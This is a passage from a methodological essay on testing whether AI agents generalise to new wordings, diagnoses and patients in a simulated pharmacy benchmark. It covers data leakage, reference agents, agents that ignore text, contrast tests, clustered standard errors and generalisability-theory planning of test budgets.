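| Diagnosis in the urological case | Closest match in the gynaecological case |
|---|---|
| Cystitis | Cystitis |
| Stress incontinence | Stress incontinence |
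| Urge incontinence | Overactive bladder |
| Prostate hyperplasia | None |

If the agent trains on the gynaecological case and is tested on the urological case, two of the four test answers, cystitis and stress incontinence, were already correct for another patient in training. A third, urge incontinence, is a typical symptom of an overactive bladder. An agent that recognises the first two but always gets the other two wrong scores 50%, twice the rate for guessing. This score would look like skill at handling new patients, even though the agent has only recognised two familiar illnesses.

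Conditions also overlap within the gynaecological case, which lists both urinary tract infection and cystitis, one kind of urinary tract infection. Comparing names alone won't find every leak. For example, thrush in the breastfeeding case and fungal infection in the gynaecological case are usually caused by the same yeast.

The cleanest solution is to hold out the urological and gynaecological cases together. This reduces the number of runs from seven to six, but leaves the agent only five patients to learn from, or four if another is needed for validation. An easier alternative is to keep the split as it is and report two scores, one for diagnoses that were also correct for a training patient and one for the rest. The difference between the scores shows how much the agent gains from knowing the illness when it doesn't know the patient.

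### Harder or just newer?

Suppose an agent scores 90% on its training variants and 30% on a new case. Some of the 60-point gap may arise because the new case is harder for any agent, not because it is new. The eye case, for example, has 11 key questions, while the baby's has four. *WILDS* gives the example of a model that has to find wheat heads in photographs. They are harder to find where the wheat grows densely, so a model trained on European fields might do badly on North American ones even if the change of region caused no errors in itself.

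The remedy is to keep the test items fixed and change the training. A reference agent also trains on the kind of material held out from the first agent, and both take the same test. *WILDS* calls this a mixed-to-test comparison. Both agents should have the same total amount of training, so the added material replaces some of the reference agent's ordinary material. The reference agent must also train on different wordings from those in the test, or it could remember the answers.

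The table continues an earlier invented example, in which an agent scored 90% in training, and adds made-up scores for reference agents.

| Test | Agent | Raw gap from training | Reference agent | Loss due to novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New wording | 85% | 5 points | 88% | 3 points |
| New diagnosis | 40% | 50 points | 85% | 45 points |
| New case | 30% | 60 points | 60% | 30 points |

New diagnoses hurt the agent's performance more than new cases do. The raw gap is largest for new cases, but the comparison with the reference agents shows that half of that gap comes from the difficulty of the cases.

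The original network can serve as the reference agent for subtask generalisation in the pharmacy, because it trained on all of a patient's diagnoses and scored 99% on new wordings of them. If a network trained without gout does badly on the same gout patients, the difficulty of those patients can't be the reason. The reference for a new patient would be a single network trained on all seven patients, which nobody has reported. It might well score below 99%, because it would have to learn seven cases at once.

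At the wording level, a random sample of phrasings should be about as difficult as the rest, so the usual comparison with familiar phrasings is good enough if each phrasing is held out in turn. If the held-out phrasings differ systematically, for example because they are all curt replies, the test needs a reference agent trained on other curt replies. Held-out phrasings can also be easier. In the robot study, they used polite openings and filler words, and OpenVLA without extra training scored 57.6% on them, compared with 47.6% on the phrasings meant for training. Li and colleagues therefore relied on the comparison with their control rather than the raw score.

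Developers usually can't retrain the largest language models, so a rough substitute is to give the model notes from episodes that present the held-out diagnosis or patient in other wordings, and compare its scores with and without the notes.

### What to record

Tests at every level need to report accuracy and the accuracy expected from guessing, which ranges from 12.5% in the gynaecological case to 25% in the two smallest cases. Averaging over cases prevents the gynaecological case, which has eight of the 37 pairs, from dominating the result. The other measures depend on the level.

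| Level | Questions asked | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Share of key questions, in new and familiar wordings | How often the diagnosis changes when only the words do |
| Subtask | Whether the agent asked a question that separates the new diagnosis from the one it named | How often a wrong answer was a correct one in training |
| Task | Share of key questions, for each case | How often a wrong answer was correct for another patient |

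The share of key questions an agent asks is less informative for a new diagnosis, because the agent can ask eight of the nine and miss the one that matters. The table of replies shows which questions would have distinguished gout from, say, bursitis, so a script can check whether the agent asked any of them.

The share of an agent's wrong answers that it saw in training can't measure seen-answer bias when only one diagnosis is missing from training. If the missing diagnosis is gout and the agent gets a gout case wrong, it must have named one of the other four diagnoses, all of which were correct answers in training. The share is therefore 100% for every agent, whether or not it is biased.

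Holding out two diagnoses at once solves this. If gout and bursitis are both missing from training, three of the four possible wrong answers for a gout patient are familiar. An unbiased agent would choose a familiar answer in about 75% of its errors, so a figure near 100% would point to a bias toward familiar answers. The 75% is approximate because some diagnoses resemble gout more than others do, so the errors of a reference agent trained on all five diagnoses are a better baseline.

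### Agents that don't read

Rewording a text doesn't affect an agent that ignores it. In the pharmacy, an agent that ignored every reply would fail the wording test, because the correct diagnosis varies and any fixed answer is right at most a quarter of the time. But an agent that ignored most of the replies could pass. In other environments, an agent can often succeed without reading at all.

Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021), in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, showed this with the type of network that Radmehr and colleagues later used. They trained one version on the text of 12 adventure games and another with each text replaced by a fixed random vector, so that even sentences differing by one word had unrelated vectors. The random-vector version earned an average of 25% of the available points, and the version that read the text earned 21%. Both played the same game in training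 and testing, so it was enough to recognise a situation and remember what had worked.

The meaning of the text can still help. In *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games*, Gu, Yao and colleagues (2022) gave an agent both a text encoder and a random code for the overall state of the game. Removing the encoder lowered its average score on six games from 36% to 21%. With only the code, the agent had to learn about two rooms separately even if they differed only by an open window. Yao and colleagues' earlier version used separate codes for the scene, the player's belongings and the location, so similar situations still shared some codes.

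Replacing every exchange with a random vector is also a simple way to check for leaks in the pharmacy. A reply in new words then has a vector unrelated to anything from training, so the network should score at chance on the wording test. If it scores clearly above chance, some test sentences must have appeared in training, or something other than the replies must reveal the diagnosis.

Robot policies can also complete some tasks without instructions. In *Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty*, Parekh, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) scrambled the words of instructions into gibberish, and their models succeeded less often but still more often than chance. The scrambling left pictures of the objects in the instructions intact, so the models still had some information about the task. But they completed some tasks even without any instruction, especially when they had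 time to recover from mistakes. Parekh and colleagues recommend testing both changes that an agent should tolerate, such as a paraphrase, and changes that should make it fail.

Li and colleagues measured this reliance by giving the robot the instruction for a different task while still scoring it on the original one. If S is its success rate with the right instruction and S′ with the wrong one, then

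language share = (S − S′) / S

A wrong instruction is a better test than a blank or scrambled one because it is fluent and familiar, so nothing in its wording marks it as an error. OpenVLA-OFT, a stronger version of OpenVLA, had a language share of 100% on a set of tasks with different goals in the same scene, but only 2% on a set where each task had its own target object. On the second set, when told to fetch the wrong object, it still fetched the original target 96% of the time, because the scene was enough to identify the task. Rewording the instructions lowered its performance by 10.4 points on the first set and had no measurable effect on the second. Its robustness on the second set is therefore no evidence that it can interpret paraphrases.

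### The list of actions in ALFWorld

*Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) describes a simple script for ALFWorld that uses the type of chore and the places where each kind of object was usually found in the training games. The script visits those places in order, checks for the object, and then carries out a fixed sequence of steps. It solved all 134 unseen games, while the expert program that comes with the benchmark solved 90.3%.

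A version of the script that read only the list of permitted actions, and not the description of the room, also solved every game. ALFWorld gives trained agents this list at every step, and "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" is on it only if the bowl is in that cabinet. When Chen and Chen added decoys, so that the list included taking the object from every location, this version's success rate dropped to 18.7%.

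Trained language models use the list too. GiGPO-7B, which did badly with synonyms, solved 91.8% of the unseen games normally, 74.6% with every description of its surroundings blanked out, and 83.6% with decoys in the list. With both changes, it solved 23.9%. A tester who reworded only the descriptions could easily conclude that the agent understands varied language, when it can solve most of the games without any descriptions.

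These games are meant to test whether an agent can handle new situations, but a fixed script passes them. Chen and Chen recommend reporting the script's score beside the agent's. For the pharmacy, the equivalent would be a short decision tree like the one the network may have learned.

### Pairing a change that matters with one that doesn't

Testing each case in at least three versions distinguishes a robust agent from an inattentive one. In the original version of the baby's case, the cause is the change of diet. The second version rewords the father's replies but keeps the cause. In the third, as many words as possible stay the same, but the mother is taking antibiotics and the baby's diet has not changed, so the cause is her medication.

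An agent that always answers "diet" looks robust to rewording because it gets the first two versions right, but it fails the third. As with a contrast set, an agent should get credit for a case only if it gets every version right. Changes that alter the correct answer should involve fewer words than changes that don't, because otherwise an agent that reacts to the amount of change would pass.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, used a similar test for instructions. They took a moment from a recorded episode and replaced the task with one for which the recorded next action was wrong. If the original task was to buy something blue and the new one asks for red, an agent that still selects blue isn't using the instruction. This error generally became more frequent as they fine-tuned their models on recorded episodes. One model correctly restated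 that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

They also replaced the task with "xxxx" and told the models they could ask for clarification. GPT-5.6-Sol acted anyway in 81% of its responses in ALFWorld, 95% in WebShop and 37% in ScienceWorld. This shows that even a recent model will act without a goal, but it is weaker evidence of inattention than the results from the swapped tasks, because some of these actions may have been harmless exploration. Selecting blue for a customer who wants red is plainly wrong.

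In the pharmacy, a changed reply has no effect if the agent never asks for it, so the triples should be run in two ways. In a full episode, the agent chooses its own questions. In a fixed conversation, it receives the same questions and replies as every other agent and only has to name the cause. Chen and Chen make the same distinction, and score their fixed situations by how far an edit shifts the agent's choice. For a diagnosis, this would be

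R = P(new correct answer, after the change) − P(same answer, before the change)

R is 1 if the agent follows the change completely and 0 if it ignores it. When Chen and Chen made a successful action appear to have failed, GiGPO-7B scored 0.03, so it almost completely ignored the change. An agent that scores well in the fixed conversation but badly in the full episode needs to ask better questions. The fixed conversation might itself be unfamiliar to the pharmacy network, which usually stops after about two questions, so the conversation should be no longer than necessary.

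Edited cases can also be unfair. Chen and Chen acknowledge that an agent may fail with decoys in its list only because it never met any in training, and they propose training a control agent on altered games to check this. In the pharmacy, a simpler safeguard is to swap every reply that differs between two diagnoses, not just one, so that the edited patient is always one of the 37 in the benchmark. Choosing two diagnoses that differ in only a few replies keeps the change small.

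## How many cases does each level need?

A test needs enough separate examples of whatever it holds out. The pharmacy benchmark's 370 variants provide only 37 examples for testing a claim about new diagnoses, one for each case-diagnosis pair, and seven for a claim about new patients. An agent that can't recognise gout will probably fail on all ten wordings of a gout case, so the last nine failures add little information to the first.

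A perfect score on only a few units proves little. If an agent would fail on a share q of all possible units, its chance of succeeding on all n randomly chosen units is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for q gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a perfect score.

| Claim about | Units | Failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| New wordings of the same pairs | 370 | 0.8% |
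| New diagnoses | 37 | 7.8% |
| New patients | 7 | 35% |

An agent could therefore succeed with all seven held-out patients and still fail with one new patient in three.

### Results from the same patient

Suppose an agent gets 90% of 37 test variants right. The standard error, which measures how much this figure would typically vary from one sample to another, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 37) ≈ 0.049

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. The formula assumes that the 37 results are independent, but an agent that finds one patient confusing may get several of that patient's diagnoses wrong. The survey statistician Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models, corrects for this:

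design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here ρ is the correlation between results from the same patient, and m is the number of variants per patient, about 5.3 in the pharmacy. Nobody has reported ρ for these agents. If we assume it is 0.2, the design effect is about 1.86, so the 37 variants give about as much information as 20 independent ones (the effective sample size). The standard error rises by a factor of √1.86, to about 0.067.

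With the individual results, a tester can estimate the correction instead of assuming it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for questions that come in groups:

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions i and j from the same group. It is positive if scores within a group tend to lie on the same side of the overall average s̄. One of Miller's examples, MGSM, has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, which closely resembles the pharmacy's ten wordings. Clustering made the standard error 1.88 times as large, so the 2,500 answers gave about the same precision as 700 independent ones.

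Solving Kish's formula for the correlation in Miller's three examples gives roughly 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Assuming 0.2 for the pharmacy is therefore reasonable, but correlations from 0.1 to 0.5 would give standard errors from about 0.06 to 0.09.

Clustered standard errors also tend to be too small when there are few groups. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum. With 11 to 20 groups, a significance test meant to give false positives 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time. With seven patients, it is safer to average each patient's results and analyse the seven averages.

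### Seven patients

Suppose each patient is held out in turn, and the agent's accuracies on the seven have a standard deviation of 0.2. This is another assumption. In the wording experiment, the hybrid agents that Radmehr and colleagues tested had standard deviations between 0 and 0.29 across patients, but nobody has measured the spread for new patients. The 95% interval is then

± 2.45 × 0.2 / √7 ≈ ± 0.185

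The multiplier is 2.45 instead of the usual 1.96 because seven numbers give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. A measured accuracy of 60% would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 41.5% to 78.5%. With the same spread, narrowing the interval to ±10 percentage points would take 18 patients, and ±5 points would take 64.

Even ±0.185 may be too narrow. The seven agents share most of their training patients, so their results aren't fully independent, and accuracies near 0% or 100% don't follow the bell curve that the formula assumes. *Position* (2025) advises against intervals based on that curve for fewer than a few hundred data points, and suggests a Bayesian model that represents the groups explicitly. This model avoids impossible results, such as an accuracy above 100%, but with seven patients its answer would depend heavily on the tester's prior assumption about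 how much patients vary.

### A fixed list or a sample?

Whether the seven patients count as a sample depends on the claim. If a pharmacy school will only ever use these seven cases, they are a fixed list, and the choice of patients adds no uncertainty. If the claim is that the agent can handle new patients, the seven are a sample from a larger population, and the uncertainty has to include how much the result could change with different patients.

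In psychology, Clark's *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973) criticised studies that tested a few words and drew conclusions about language in general, while their statistics allowed only for differences between people. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* illustrates the problem with two possible titles for one brain-imaging study. In the first, a brain region responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the second, it responds more to nouns than to verbs. The data are the same, but the second title requires treating the words as a sample of nouns and verbs. In simulations reported in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson found that tests which ignored one source of variation could, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times as many false positives as intended.

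The US standards agency NIST now makes the same distinction for AI. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for generalised accuracy are wider, and NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

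In the pharmacy, the standard error of 0.067 therefore suits a claim about patients beyond these. For a claim about new wordings of the same 37 pairs, even 0.049 is probably too large, because it includes variation between pairs, which are now fixed. However, each patient had a separate network, so an unlucky training run could lower the scores for all of that patient's diagnoses. This is a reason to repeat the training even if the patients are fixed.

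The same question arises for the wordings, because GPT-4 wrote them all. If the claim is that an agent understands real patients however they express themselves, each writer arguably counts as one case, so the benchmark has only one case.

Nobody drew any of this material at random, so one could object to treating it as a sample. Radmehr and colleagues chose health problems from a curriculum, so the interval applies to patients chosen in a similar way and may not apply to all pharmacy patients. Treating the seven patients as fixed doesn't solve this problem, because it gives no basis for claims about other patients.

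### Comparing two agents

Comparing agents takes even more test items if each score has its own independent error. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, calculates how many items a test needs for an 80% chance of detecting a given difference. The pharmacy network's accuracy was 99% and GPT-4's was 84%. By the standard formula, detecting that difference takes about 50 independent items per agent. The original test had fewer, so it is unsurprising that the difference in accuracy fell just short of significance.

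A paired comparison on the same patients reduces this error. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two agents' scores. With seven patients and a standard error of 0.076 for each agent, the result is 0.107 if r is 0 and 0.076 if r is 0.5. This also applies when the second agent is a reference agent that trained on the held-out material. If novelty lowers accuracy by about the same amount for every patient, seven patients may be enough to measure the loss. If it ruins the agent's performance with some patients and hardly matters with others, the correlation will be low and pairing won't help much.

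### What medical examiners found

Medical schools have the same problem when they test students. A student who diagnoses one patient well may do badly with the next, which examiners call case specificity. In *The reliability of the College of Intensive Care Medicine*, Hoffman, Swanson and colleagues (2024) studied an examination in Australia and New Zealand where each candidate sees two intensive-care patients. Candidates described the difficulty of the cases as a "lucky dip", and across 296 attempts the correlation between a candidate's two scores was only 0.30.

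Such a low correlation could come from measurement error rather than from candidates having a separate skill for each kind of patient. Kreiter and Bergus point out in *Case Specificity* that measures of clinical skill contain a lot of error, which alone makes two scores agree less. Whatever the cause, a candidate's score on one case is a poor basis for predicting their score on the next.

Generalisability theory separates these sources of variation. It has two stages. A G-study estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from candidates, cases, examiners and other sources. A D-study then uses those estimates to predict how reliable a different examination would be, for example one with more cases. Hoffman and colleagues obtained these estimates for a single examiner's score:

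| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates' general proficiency | 0.651 | 25.0% |
| Cases, including how well each suits the candidate | 1.653 | 63.4% |
| Examiners' strictness | 0.091 | 3.5% |
| Other error | 0.213 | 8.2% |

The examiners' share is probably too low, because the two examiners discussed each candidate before recording their final scores. With c cases and e examiners per case, the reliability is the candidates' share of the variance that remains after averaging:

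reliability = 0.651 / (0.651 + 1.653/c + 0.304/(c × e))

The 0.304 combines the last two rows of the table. The current two cases with two examiners each give a reliability of 0.42, well below the 0.8 that high-stakes examinations usually require. Reaching 0.8 would take 11 cases. Spreading each candidate's four scores over four cases, with one examiner each, would raise the reliability to 0.57.

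This is why many medical examinations use a long series of short cases. Trejo-Mejía, Sánchez-Mendiola and colleagues (2016) studied one such examination, with 18 stations, in *Reliability analysis of the objective structured clinical examination using generalizability theory*. *Script Concordance Tests*, a guide to written tests of clinical reasoning, recommends about three questions per case and reports reliabilities above 0.75 for one-hour tests with 20 cases and 60 questions.

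One question per case isn't always best, though. In *How specific is case specificity?*, Norman, Bordage and colleagues (2006) analysed three Canadian examinations taken by 6,342 graduating students. About 80% of the error came from differences between questions within a case, and the rest from differences between cases. For a fixed examination time, reliability was lowest with one question per case and highest with two or three, although it varied only from 0.541 to 0.579. Much of what looks like case specificity may therefore come from differences between individual questions.

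For each of those questions, students had to make a different decision about the same patient. In the pharmacy, the closest equivalent is a different diagnosis for the same patient, because the agent has to interpret different evidence. A tenth wording of one diagnosis is more like repeating the same question. The Canadian results therefore support testing several diagnoses per patient, but not many wordings of each.

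### More wordings or more cases?

A D-study can also plan a test for agents. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses one to divide a computing budget between items, prompt variants and repeated runs. For a pharmacy test with C cases, D diagnoses per case and W wordings per diagnosis, the squared standard error for a claim about new patients is

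V_case/C + V_diagnosis/(C × D) + V_wording/(C × D × W)

Adding cases reduces every term, but adding wordings reduces only the last. The table is based on an assumed agent accuracy of 60% and three variances of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.12, the last of which includes chance differences between runs. These numbers are invented, but they fit the earlier assumption that accuracy has a standard deviation of about 0.2 across patients.

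| Cases | Diagnoses per case | Wordings | Episodes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 1 | 35 | ± 0.23 |
| 7 | 5 | 10 | 350 | ± 0.19 |
| 14 | 5 | 5 | 350 | ± 0.12 |
| 35 | 5 | 2 | 350 | ± 0.08 |
| 70 | 5 | 1 | 350 | ± 0.06 |

With seven cases, running ten times as many episodes narrows the interval only from 0.23 to 0.19, and even unlimited wordings would leave it at 0.185. Spreading the same 350 episodes over 70 cases would make it a third as wide.

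Repeating each episode has the same limitation as adding wordings. Miller gives an example where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. Answering each one six times instead of once reduces the variance by five ninths, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) notes that agreement between repeated runs shows only that a result is stable for that prompt and model.

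Episodes cost little to run, but cases are expensive to write because each needs a full set of replies and expert review. A new wording needs only a checked paraphrase. If writing a case costs k times as much as adding one wording for each of its diagnoses, the variances above imply that the best number of wordings per diagnosis is about √(0.6k). That is two or three wordings if a case costs ten times as much, and about eight if it costs a hundred times as much. Ten wordings may therefore have been a sensible use of money for the original benchmark, even though seven cases are too few for a precise claim about new patients.

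The best way to split the budget also depends on the claim. For subtask generalisation with these seven patients, the money should go towards more diagnoses. At 40% accuracy, the existing 37 pairs give an interval of about ±16 points if their results are independent, and narrowing it to ±10 points would take about 92 pairs. For wording generalisation, one held-out wording of each pair already gives about ±10 points at 90% accuracy, so paying other people to write the replies would be more useful than asking GPT-4 for another ten versions.
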